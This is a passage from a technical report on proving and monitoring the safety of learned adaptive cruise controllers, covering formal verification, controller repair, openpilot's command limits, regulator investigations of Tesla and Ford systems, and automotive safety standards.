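Reachability analysis can still prove safety for unlimited time if the sets stop growing. Suppose a controller removes a tenth of the car's speed error at each step, and disturbances add up to 0.1 m/s in either direction. Errors between −2 and 2 m/s then lie between −1.9 and 1.9 m/s after one step. The new set fits inside the old one, and the same controller and equations apply at every step, so the error always stays within 2 m/s. Tools can search for such a set, but they find one only if their approximations are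 tight enough. In their own case studies, Teuber and colleagues found that approximation errors prevented leading reachability tools from giving guarantees for unlimited time.

### Proving the rules first, then checking the network

The other method avoids repeated steps altogether. Engineers write a model of car-following in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems in which a computer makes decisions at certain moments and physical motion continues in between. The safety claim has this form:

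start → [(control; motion)*] no collision

The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the square brackets for every possible outcome. If the starting condition holds, no sequence of decisions and motion, however long, may lead to a collision.

The control part describes every action a controller is allowed to take, rather than one particular controller. In the cruise-control example by Teuber and colleagues, the controller is always allowed to brake fully. It may hold its speed or choose another acceleration only if the gap and the speed satisfy extra conditions.

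Prebet and colleagues prove safety by induction. They start from states that have at least one car length between the cars and satisfy the braking-distance rule, calculated with the weakest braking guaranteed for the ego car. Every permitted round of control and motion preserves both conditions, so the cars never collide. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checked this proof in less than a minute for the case where the ego car follows another car.

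The network is added only after this proof. A method called ModelPlex converts the permitted actions into a formula that relates the current state to the next command. The formula's main case is the test described earlier for switching to a fallback, which requires the spare distance, m, to be larger than the distance that the chosen acceleration uses up before the next control decision, at most T seconds later.

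A runtime monitor can evaluate this formula for the car's current state, but a verifier must prove it for every state with m > 0. If the proof succeeds, the induction extends the result to trips of any length, even though the verifier has examined only a single decision.

A network that accelerates too strongly in just one of these states fails the check, even if no lead driver braked hard in its tests.

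The approach grew out of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018), which limited a learning controller to actions proved safe and tried several versions of this in a simple model of adaptive cruise control. This restriction protects the car from the network's mistakes but doesn't establish whether the network makes any. Checking the network itself seemed impractical at first. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) called this computationally infeasible during training, because leading tools had failed to verify even one of its networks within half an hour.

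Teuber and colleagues made the check practical for small networks. The main obstacle was that stopping distance depends on the square of speed, while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Their method divides the problem into pieces with linear approximations and uses exact calculations where a violation seems possible. If the network fails the check, the tool can list every region of states in which the network chooses a forbidden action.

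### What the highway study found

Prebet and colleagues applied this method to a highway case study from ABZ 2025, a formal methods conference. Their proof covers one lane and a lead car that can change its acceleration at any time, which is more realistic than the constant-speed lead car in the example by Teuber and colleagues. The network chooses whether to brake, hold speed or accelerate, and it learned to drive in a simulator called highway-env.

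The first network failed the check. After 3.6 hours, the verifier had listed 14,917 regions with forbidden actions. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, and braking could have prevented all of them. When the lead car braked as hard as possible, the simulations produced 3,593 crashes.

The researchers trace these failures to the training. Simulated drivers rarely braked hard, so the network had few emergency stops to learn from. The simulator also always gave the ego car full braking power, although the specification allows weaker brakes. In a separate test, the lead car made an emergency stop while the ego car had the weakest brakes the specification allows. Under the network's control, the ego car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, even though it could have avoided a collision from every starting state.

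They then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, on harder situations in which other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round. This network completed 1,000 test runs behind a braking lead car without a crash, but the verifier found 11,059 regions with forbidden actions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from those regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. The researchers deliberately started these simulations where the network was known to fail, so the counts are not crash rates, but they show that 1,000 crash-free test runs can miss many dangerous states.

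Neither network passed, so the study did not produce a learned controller that is safe without supervision. However, two safeguards based on the same formula made the first network usable. One replaced forbidden actions with a fallback, and the other chose the network's highest-ranked permitted action. With either safeguard, crashes behind a braking lead car fell from 996 to zero in 1,000 runs.

The study also found that the simulator did not follow its own written specification. In the specification, the "brake" action always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's original setting it lowered the car's target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. Because their proof did not apply to this setting, Prebet and colleagues switched to one with direct braking before training their networks.

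In 181 of the simulations in ordinary traffic and 40 of those behind a braking car, the ego car crashed even when it braked fully, which the proof rules out. The cause was the simulator's time step. If a simulator moves a car at the speed it had at the beginning of each step, a car braking from 30 m/s travels 1.5 m too far at 10 steps per second and 0.15 m too far at 100. With finer steps, the crashes under full braking disappeared, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

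In both cases the researchers treated the model as correct and the simulator as wrong. They had a written specification to justify that choice, and they acknowledge that other projects may not have one. An engineer who finds such a mismatch in a real car would need road measurements to decide which to correct.

### Repairing a controller that fails

If a controller fails the check, engineers can't use it unsupervised. Retraining may remove one fault and introduce another. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* presents ReachECO, a repair method that changes the controller's commands only in selected states and then verifies the result.

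Finding the right states is difficult because the decisive mistake may happen long before the crash. Suppose the ego car is closing on the lead car at 15 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s². It needs five seconds and 37.5 m to match the lead car's speed. If it has not started braking by the time the gap shrinks to 37.5 m, it is in a lost state. The collision may follow dozens of control steps later, and changing only the last command before impact would not prevent it.

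ReachECO therefore works both forward and backward. It computes the reachable states step by step until some of them become unsafe, then looks for a different command at the latest step. If no command there leads to safety, it goes back one more step and searches for a safe path that is one step longer. The controller can have only one command for each group of states, so repairs for different failures can conflict. A solver looks for a combination that fixes all the failures. The forward analysis then resumes from the earliest step that the repair affects.

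The researchers trained five cruise controllers. Before the repair, they collided in 12 to 33% of 1,000 simulated drives each, and afterwards in none. All five repaired controllers also reached a fixed point, which proves them safe for unlimited time in the model. The repair time depended mainly on how much ReachECO knew about the lost states:

| Information about lost states | Average time for repair and verification, starting gaps up to 30 m |
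|---|---|
| None beyond the collision itself | 163 s |
| Learned during the repair | 29 s |
| Partly computed beforehand | 11 s |
| Known exactly | 3 s |

If the lost set is known exactly, ReachECO only has to keep the next state out of it. Otherwise, the method has to follow each alternative for many steps to find out whether it ends in a collision.

This search is shorter than it would be for a real car because the model allows relative accelerations of up to 100 m/s², more than ten times the braking of a hard stop on a dry road. From a gap of 30 m, a car with such brakes can match speeds within eight steps whenever it can avoid a collision. With braking of 3 m/s², it could take 45 steps. The researchers found the general search infeasible for starting gaps of up to 100 m, where it had to look at least 11 steps ahead. When they allowed only full braking as a repair, the search took 19 seconds.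 For car-following, engineers can also avoid the long search by calculating the lost states from the braking-distance formula.

The model's assumption that the lead car drives at a constant speed limits the guarantee more than its unrealistic brakes do. The controller needs only the gap and the relative speed, and at equal speeds any positive gap counts as safe. A positive gap may not be enough if the lead car can brake harder than the ego car. A proof for that case would need to track both cars' speeds separately, which adds a dimension to every set.

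ReachECO also requires a controller that assigns one fixed command to each cell of a grid of states, which an ordinary network does not do. The five controllers are digital circuits made of small lookup tables. The verifier can read off the exact command for each cell instead of bounding a network's output, and a repair adds a small circuit that corrects the chosen cells. For comparison, the researchers retrained ordinary networks on their failures until the verifier used by Prebet and colleagues accepted them. Retraining took 29 minutes on average and changed the command in 48% of states, while ReachECO, with the same knowledge of lost states, took two seconds and changed the command in 8%.

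### Proof before deployment or bounds at runtime?

A proof covers states that no test has visited, and a network proved safe needs no emergency interventions to correct its own decisions. But if the network chooses a forbidden action in even one region of the chosen set, the proof fails, even if the car would hardly ever enter that region. Such a network can still be used with a monitor, which only has to intervene when the car is in one of those regions.

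The highway check took hours on a computer outside the car, but a proved network needs no extra computation on the road. A monitor has to finish its calculation at every step while the car drives, which took Lan and colleagues 6 milliseconds on average for a network of 30 neurons. The larger obstacle for proofs is the size of the system. According to Sasaki and colleagues, no controller in the competition has more than 1,000 neurons or more than 12 inputs. By comparison, a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, each with 256 possible levels (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*). A proof for the controller therefore usually assumes that the camera supplies correct distances.

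Retraining the network invalidates its check but not the proof of the driving rules. Engineers can keep the formula and rerun the verifier, which may take hours for each new version. With a monitor based on an interval observer, they may only have to load the new weights. A controller that keeps learning while the car drives can't rely on an earlier check, and Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest verifying such components at runtime.

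A proof and a runtime monitor both depend on the car model. Fulton and Platzer write that verification gives confidence "only if reality matches the verified model". If the brakes are weaker than assumed, the proof and the monitor's braking rule are wrong by the same amount, but the monitor receives measurements that can reveal the error.

### Turning assumptions into runtime checks

Because of this dependence, a monitor is useful even for a proved controller. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe each component by a contract, which lists its guarantees and the assumptions they depend on. The assumptions become runtime guards, which trigger a fail-safe action when the car leaves the conditions that the proof covers. For a camera network, the contract might cover only images close to known examples, and any other image would trigger the guard.

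For the highway proof, the guards could look like this:

| Assumption | Check while driving | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The ego car can still stop behind the lead car | Calculate m from the worst values within the state bounds | Sensor errors beyond the assumed limits |
| The lead car brakes at β_l or less | Compare successive speed readings | Harder braking that has not started yet |
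| The ego car can brake at β_e or more | Compare commanded and measured braking | A slippery road on which the car has not braked yet |
| The controller runs at least every T seconds | Compare the times of its decisions | A faulty clock |
| No car enters from another lane | Watch for sudden drops in the gap | A car that the sensors detect late |

Several of these checks detect a violation only after it has begun. If engineers assume that the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², they expect it to travel at least 56.25 m while stopping from 30 m/s. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops in 45 m. An ego car that kept exactly the required distance is then 11.25 m short, and even with an immediate alarm, it can avoid a crash only by braking harder than the proof assumed. Engineers therefore need to choose limits that real traffic rarely exceeds, even when the car has runtime checks.

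When Fulton and Platzer's controller detects that the model no longer fits, it stops optimising its driving and tries to return to states that the model describes. Prebet and colleagues had to weaken this kind of check because their simulator differed from the model so often that the safeguard, which selects among permitted actions, would have been inactive in most states. They checked only whether the car could still stop in time, and relaxed the speed limits in that check because the simulator sometimes exceeded them. The safeguard then prevented every crash in 1,000 runs behind a braking car. This result is test evidence rather than proof, because the simulated cars did not always move as the proof assumes.

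## What limits do cars on the road enforce, and how have they performed?

The best-documented safeguards in cars on the road include a check that rejects acceleration commands outside a fixed range and automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is close. None of these safeguards uses state bounds. Researchers have tried formally safe controllers on trucks, but the evidence about cars people drive every day comes from release notes, simulations, insurance claims and the files of US investigators.

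### Which parts of cruise control are learned?

The most open example is openpilot, driver-assistance software with public code. A company called comma sells a device that runs it, which drivers connect to their own cars. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) put openpilot's use at more than 300 car models and 100 million miles.

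openpilot controls speed in one of two modes, which comma describes in *openpilot 0.10*, its release notes from 2025. In Chill mode, a neural network detects the lead car and a hand-written policy keeps the distance. In Experimental mode, a network goes directly from camera images to an acceleration, which engineers call end-to-end control. The company plans to bring end-to-end control to Chill mode as well.

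According to the 2026 notes, *openpilot 0.11*, comma first trained a world model, a network with 2 billion parameters that generates driving video, on 2.5 million minutes of recordings from openpilot users. The newer network, which is much smaller, then drove inside the generated video and learned to copy the actions the world model suggested. The previous simulator could show only small changes in speed, and networks trained in it did not reliably settle at a reasonable motorway speed. Users of the test version now choose Experimental mode more often than the older policy, although this measures preference, not safety.

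End-to-end control makes a monitor harder to build. openpilot still estimates where the lead car is, but it uses this estimate only for the display and a lead-car fallback. The methods for bounding a network with five inputs don't work for one that takes video as input, and a monitor would need its own measurement of the gap.

Carmakers disclose less. Tesla switched from combining radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) describes how Ford's cruise control uses a camera and radar to detect and classify objects. These accounts identify sensors and a few thresholds, but they do not give the largest possible distance error, which a sound monitor needs, or show whether a network or a hand-written formula chooses the acceleration. Ford sent the regulator a table of vehicle records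 but marked it confidential.

### How openpilot limits commands

openpilot's commands reach the car through the panda, an interface device with its own safety firmware. Chen and colleagues give the permitted range as −3.5 to 2 m/s². If a command lies outside this range, the firmware blocks it instead of correcting it as a safety filter would.

The firmware starts in a silent mode that sends nothing to the car. Once software selects a working mode, the firmware can allow or block control messages depending on its state, according to the documentation for opendbc, the project that contains the safety code. In *Safety*, comma lists two main safety requirements for openpilot. The driver must always be able to take over at once by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path or speed too quickly for the driver to react. For the second requirement, comma follows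 the limits in ISO's cruise control standard.

The firmware's checks don't depend on the neural network, so a developer can replace the network without changing the firmware, as in the Simplex architecture. The firmware is also easy to test. Its checks compare a number with a threshold, so comma's engineers only need to test values near each threshold. They also deliberately insert errors into the safety code to see whether the tests catch them, which takes 30 seconds.

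Simplex, however, relies on a fallback controller that can stop the car. In openpilot, the fallback is the driver. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an article by comma, states that at this level of automation "doing nothing is always a safe option", but this is true only if an attentive driver takes over.

### A permitted command can still cause a crash

Suppose the ego car is travelling at 30 m/s, 100 m behind a stationary queue, and the network commands it to hold its speed. The commanded acceleration is zero, which is within the permitted range, so the firmware passes the command at every step until the car hits the queue 3.3 seconds later. A monitor with bounds on the gap and the speeds would have flagged the command from the start, because the car needs 129 m to stop even at 3.5 m/s², the hardest braking the firmware allows.

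The limit can also block a correct command. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car after 56 m, but the firmware would reject that command. At 3.5 m/s², the car would still be travelling at 14 m/s (51 km/h) when it reached the queue.

A command limit restricts how fast an error can grow while the driver reacts. If the network wrongly accelerates at 2 m/s² and the driver needs 2.5 seconds to respond, the car gains 5 m/s and loses 6 m of its gap. The driver can usually recover from that if the lead car holds a constant speed. But if the lead driver brakes at 8 m/s² during those 2.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by 31 m. A driver who started 52 m behind then has 21 m left and is closing at 25 m/s, which is too fast to avoid a crash.

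### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is closer to a state monitor because it checks the gap and the closing speed instead of the command. Chen and colleagues simulated a system that applies 90% of full braking when the time to collision falls below v_e/3.8 seconds, with v_e in m/s. Full braking follows at v_e/9.8. The first threshold is equivalent to

d < v_e·(v_e − v_l)/3.8

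In the earlier example, both cars travel at 30 m/s, 52 m apart, and the lead driver brakes at 8 m/s². The system reacts after 0.8 seconds. If it then brakes at 8 m/s² too, the ego car stops 28 m behind the lead car, but the ego car would crash if cruise control limited its braking to 3 m/s².

Unlike the braking-distance rule, this threshold doesn't account for what the lead driver might do next. At equal speeds the right-hand side is zero, so nothing triggers when the ego car is 5 m behind another and both are travelling at 30 m/s. If the lead driver then brakes hard, a 0.2-second delay in the ego car's brakes is enough to use up the gap.

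Emergency braking can also fail together with the cruise control if both rely on the same distance estimate. Chen and colleagues tested this by connecting openpilot 0.9.7, which predates the new training method, to a driving simulator. The test car, travelling at 50 mph (80 km/h), approached slower traffic in six situations while the software received a distance to the lead car that was wrong by at least 10 m. Without safeguards, all 120 drives ended in an accident.

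| Safeguard | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Emergency braking that uses the false distance | 19% |
| Learned backup controller with correct sensor data | 33% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 s | 40% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking that uses the false distance | 51% |
| Emergency braking with its own correct distance | 100% |

The command limits added five percentage points to the driver's result, or six drives out of 120, a difference that could be due to chance. The study did not test the limits alone. The learned backup controller prevented nearly all the collisions with the lead car, but it steered badly, and the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 66% of drives.

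The perfect score in the last row is partly due to how early the simulated system brakes. At 50 mph, it begins 90% braking for a stationary car 131 m away, when gentle braking at 1.9 m/s² would still be enough to stop in time. A production car with this setting would brake hard in many situations that its driver was about to resolve.

Adding safeguards did not always prevent more accidents. When the researchers falsified both the distance and the curvature that guides the steering, a driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. With command limits and emergency braking added, that share fell to 50–52%. Emergency braking had priority over the driver in the simulation, and preventing many of these accidents required steering.

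A state bound could have caught two other failures. In one situation, the lead car drove at 30 mph and then braked suddenly to a stop. The ego car crashed in 10 of 20 drives, even with correct readings. If the ego car brakes at 3.5 m/s² and the lead car at 8 m/s², the braking-distance rule requires a gap of 60 m at those speeds. A monitor using that rule would have required the ego car to brake long before the lead car did.

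In the second failure, openpilot stopped detecting the lead car once the gap was down to about 2 m, and it accelerated into it. An interval observer would not need a second sensor to catch this error. It assumes a limit on how fast the lead car can pull away, so a car that was 2 m ahead a tenth of a second ago must still be close. The car could be gone only if it had changed lanes, and a cautious monitor would block acceleration until it had evidence of that. The false distance is harder to catch because the bounds shift with the error, as they do with a slowly drifting sensor, so the monitor needs an independent measurement.

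An earlier study of openpilot, *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021), supports the same conclusion. It searched for dangerous errors in how the software combined camera and radar data, and none of the errors it found triggered openpilot's collision warning.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest road test of learned cruise controllers had a different aim, to smooth traffic. In dense traffic, small speed changes can grow into stop-and-go waves that waste fuel. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, led by four US universities, ran 100 automated vehicles on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls it the largest field test of its kind and confirms that the vehicles used controllers trained by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error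 method described earlier.

In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) explain how they trained such controllers. They recorded real cars on Interstate 24 and replayed the recordings in a one-lane simulation, where a network learned to follow the recorded cars using less fuel. The network received the speed and distance of the vehicle ahead and some information about traffic further down the road. When 4% of the simulated vehicles used the controller, fuel consumption fell by more than 15% on recordings with many stop-and-go waves.

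The researchers could also watch the traffic around their cars. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes almost 300 cameras on more than 40 roadside poles, which capture over 150,000 vehicles a day. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) used these cameras in a separate test on the same motorway to show that a single Toyota could locally dissipate a traffic wave. The Toyota's hand-written controller could set the acceleration only while the driver had the car's own adaptive cruise control switched on.

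These results concern traffic flow and energy, and are little help in estimating how often rare dangerous errors occur. If each of the 100 cars had driven for ten hours, a controller that broke its safety distance once in 10,000 hours would probably have shown no violation in the fleet's 1,000 hours of driving. The training inputs do suggest that a monitor would be practical, since a car that measures its own speed and the speed and distance of the vehicle ahead has all the inputs for the braking-distance rule.

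### What insurance claims and crash reports show

Insurance data cover far more driving than any trial. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), use them to compare cars with and without particular features. GM Authority's *Some active safety features aren't preventing collisions according to IIHS* (2024) reports that property damage claims were 25% lower for cars with adaptive cruise control, collision warning and emergency braking, and 13% lower for cars with only the warning and braking. Taken at face value, these figures mean that adaptive cruise control prevented about one in seven of the claims that remained with warning and braking alone.

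The benefit did not appear in every car model. eDriving reports that claims for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 were 8% lower with warning and emergency braking, and that adaptive cruise control did not lower them further.

These features were not assigned at random, so buyers who pay for adaptive cruise control may drive more on motorways, where a typical mile carries less risk of a minor collision, or may be more careful. The claims also don't record the type of road. CleanTechnica (2024) points out that the many claims for low-speed bumps would dilute any benefit on fast roads.

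Jessica Cicchino of IIHS tried to reduce this problem by counting only the crashes that partial automation, which combines adaptive cruise control with steering, could plausibly prevent. She used police reports from 17 states for 2013 to 2022, but could not tell whether a driver had switched the system on. Road type offers a partial check. Drivers rarely use such systems on residential streets, so if the equipped cars also crash less often there, something other than the system must explain part of the difference. The president of IIHS compared partial automation to power windows, and IIHS (2024) concluded that it gave the BMW and Nissan models studied no additional safety benefit.

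These results do not measure the effect of learned control, because the cars differ in sensors, software and owners, and the claims do not record which components used a neural network.

### Braking for no reason

US regulators have investigated two opposite faults. The first is braking when the road is clear. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 into 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022, and closed it on 29 June 2026. The agency counted about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, nearly all in Tesla's own records. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They usually ended the braking by pressing the accelerator.

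The reported braking ranges from gentle to nearly as hard as a car can brake. Losing 10 mph in three seconds requires a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², and losing 20 mph in one second requires 8.9 m/s². A command limit would make this fault less severe but wouldn't prevent it. For example, openpilot's limit of 3.5 m/s² would have capped the loss at 8 mph in the first second but still allowed a loss of 23 mph over three seconds.

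NHTSA identified no collisions, and a rough calculation shows why they would be rare. If the ego car slows by 20 mph and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by about 13 m. At 30 m/s, the driver behind would hit the ego car only if following less than half a second behind it.

A monitor that checks only for a minimum gap would not have caught the fault. If the camera software reports a car that isn't there, the lower bound on the gap drops and the monitor triggers braking too. Catching the error requires a second rule, such as a ban on hard braking when the bounds show plenty of room, and another sensor to check the camera against. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the removal of radar. Checking for continuity between readings helps less here than when a lead car vanishes from the data, because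 a false object that appears suddenly can look like a real car cutting in.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of how common the fault was. Reports to NHTSA rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022, and their timing followed a recall, news coverage and the opening of the investigation. Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022. Owners filed 45 reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, which could reflect better software, fading publicity or both. NHTSA closed the case because the hazard was low, and stated that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

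### Stationary cars at motorway speed

The opposite fault is failing to brake for a car that is really there. In April 2024, after two fatal crashes, NHTSA began investigating Ford's BlueCruise, which combines adaptive cruise control with hands-free steering. It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in January 2025, covering about 129,000 Mustang Mach-Es. By then it had found 32 crashes and 2,004 non-crash reports involving these and similar Fords. In six of the crashes, the Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. The investigation was still open in April 2026, when ArcaMax published Ford's response to a separate report on the fatal crashes.

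That report, NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), comes from the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 74.7 mph (33.4 m/s) | 72.4 mph (32.4 m/s) |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Obstacle | One stationary car | Two stationary cars |
| Braking or steering before impact | None | None |
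| Ford driver | Distracted, probably by the navigation screen | Impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

Ford designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary vehicles at high speed. NTSB puts the threshold at 65 mph, and NHTSA puts it at 62 mph. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking without cause. This choice creates the reverse of the Tesla problem, since ignoring doubtful objects reduces needless braking but means the system will sometimes miss a car.

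Emergency braking did not make up for this limitation. It uses the same kinds of sensors as Ford's cruise control and needs high-confidence detection from the camera and radar together. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to react to a stationary car when approaching it at high speed in the dark. Drivers could also switch emergency braking off and keep using BlueCruise. Starting with BlueCruise version 1.4, Ford requires emergency braking to be on.

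The driver was the last safeguard. BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes and gives an alert when the driver has looked away for five seconds. A car at 33.4 m/s covers 167 m in that time. A brief glance at the road resets the timer, so a driver can look away repeatedly without an alert.

A limit on commands would not have prevented either crash, because holding speed is always permitted. A bound on the gap could have prevented one only if it accounted for the stationary car. If the monitor treats every stationary radar echo as a possible obstacle, its bounds are more likely to contain the true gap, but the car will brake for bridges. If it discards those echoes, as Ford's cruise control does at high speed, its bounds can exclude the true gap to a stopped car.

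Traffic ahead makes the problem harder. In both crashes, another car had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier. A monitor that follows the car ahead computes a safe gap on the assumption that this car needs some distance to stop, but when it changes lanes, the new lead car is already stationary. If the obstacle came into view two seconds before impact, a car travelling at 33.4 m/s would have 67 m left in which to brake. Braking at 8 m/s² would reduce the impact speed to about 7 m/s (24 km/h), while braking at 3 m/s² would reduce it only to 27 m/s (96 km/h).

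A speed limit based on sensor range, like the one in Althoff and colleagues' controller, would have been more reliable. If Ford's sensors could confirm a stationary car only within 60 m at night, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² could go no faster than 31 m/s (111 km/h). Both Fords were exceeding that speed. If the car braked at 3 m/s², the limit would be 19 m/s (68 km/h), which few drivers would accept on a motorway.

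In Philadelphia, even comparing the car's speed with the posted limit would have raised an alarm, if the car had detected the work zone's limit. At 45 mph, full braking could have stopped the Ford in 25 m instead of 66 m, and the car would have been slow enough for its cruise control to respond to stationary cars.

Ford maintains that its system is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* reports the company's figure of more than half a billion miles driven, and 32 crashes reported to regulators since 2021 in which its technology may have been active. That is about 16 million miles per crash, but it is not a usable crash rate because hands-free driving works only on selected motorways, where crashes are rarer than on other roads. Ford's condition that drivers pay attention also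 excludes the failures that led to the two fatal crashes.

The crash count is also uncertain. The NTSB found that Ford's data transmissions do not report airbag deployment directly, that Ford learned of some crashes late, and that manufacturers differ in how many incidents they report and from what sources. Ford's recorders do not store whether the cruise control's speed-limit function was on, or which speed limit the car had detected.

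## What do standards and regulators require of learned driving functions?

Ford designed its cruise control not to respond to stationary vehicles at high speed, so it could fail to brake for one even when every part worked. Carmakers analyse hazards like this under one standard, and hazards caused by faults such as short circuits or software bugs under another. A learned component can cause both kinds. None of the main standards or regulations requires a monitor that computes state bounds, but such a monitor can provide some of the evidence they call for.

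### Four standards

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, but not the nominal performance of those systems (ISO, 2018). The standard applies, for example, when a memory error changes one of a neural network's weights and the car accelerates towards the lead car. If the network instead accelerates because its training data contained no hard-braking lead cars, the electronics are working as built and the standard does not cover the hazard.

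ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers gaps in training. ISO (2022) defines this safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from inadequate specification or performance. The standard applies to automation levels 1 to 5, and adaptive cruise control without steering is level 1. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver looking away for too long. It excludes cyberattacks, for which carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434.

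ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI (ISO, 2024). It covers inadequate outputs, design errors and random hardware errors in AI elements, and describes properties that engineers can use to argue that a system is safe. It concentrates on machine learning but leaves out the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less agreement than a full international standard.

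UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), sets requirements for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a product is safe. It covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it does not apply to cruise control with a responsible driver, though engineers can still use its safety-case method for these systems.

| Standard | Current edition | Successor |
|---|---|---|
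| ISO 26262 | Second, December 2018 | Third edition in preparation; Part 8 at the draft ballot stage |
| ISO 21448 | First, June 2022 | Working draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | New ISO 8800 series, registered October 2026 |
| UL 4600 | Third, March 2023 | None listed |

All three ISO documents are due for revision. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on Part 8 of ISO 26262, which covers supporting processes, on 14 October 2026. Part 9, which contains the rules for dividing safety requirements, was at an earlier stage in March, when ISO closed the comment period on a working draft. UL Solutions predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would not appear before 2027, and the ballot on Part 8 runs into January 2027. ISO began studying a working draft of the revised ISO 21448 in July 2026.

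The AI guidance is the least settled. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered a project for the general requirements of a full standard on AI safety in road vehicles. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists a technical report begun in June 2026. A carmaker designing a learned cruise controller now has to work from documents that will change while the car is on sale.

### How dangerous is a wrong acceleration?

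In a cruise controller where a neural network chooses the acceleration and a monitor computes state bounds and can brake, the hazard is that the ego car accelerates towards the lead car without reason. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016), a hazard analysis of conventional cruise control, also lists unintended acceleration.

Under ISO 26262, engineers give each hazard three ratings, which together determine its automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The level sets how rigorously they must design and test the parts involved, from A, the least demanding, to D, the most. Hazards below A are labeled QM (quality management), which means ordinary development practice is enough. The ratings below are illustrative; a carmaker would have to justify its own.

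| Rating | Scale | Cruise control at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening, survival uncertain) | S3: a crash at motorway speed can kill |
| Exposure | E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high) | E4: drivers follow other cars on most trips |
| Controllability | C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) | C2: an attentive driver can normally brake in time |

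*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's table of levels. When all three ratings are above zero, their sum determines the level: 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while any lower sum gives QM. The example adds up to 9, or ASIL C, which is also the level of some types of unintended acceleration and braking in the paper's own examples.

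The level depends heavily on the driver. If a driver can easily correct the error, controllability improves to C1 and the level drops to B. A command limit like openpilot's supports the C1 rating because it slows how quickly an error grows. If the driver has stopped watching the road, C3 would be more realistic and the level would rise to D. Abbaspour and colleagues expect more automation to push some systems to higher levels for this reason.

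A function with a low integrity level can still be hazardous. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a hands-off driving feature that switches itself on where it shouldn't. They classified the safety goal as QM because the driver remains responsible, but their ISO 21448 analysis found a hazard with severity S2, which means severe injuries, and controllability C2. In the ISO 26262 table, these ratings give QM only if exposure is E2 or lower, so the classification depends on the situation being rare.

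ISO 21448 requires engineers to assess the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion. One such criterion requires the system to be at least as safe as the system or competent human driver it replaces. Another, called positive risk balance, requires the safety benefits to outweigh any new risks. Engineers break the chosen criterion down into measurable targets for simulations, track tests and road tests.

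### Dividing the requirement between network and monitor

The safety goal for the example could be that the ego car must always be able to stop behind the lead car while cruise control is active. Every part that helps achieve this goal inherits ASIL C. That rating is hard to apply to a neural network, because nobody wrote the network's rules and reviewers can't trace each one back to a requirement.

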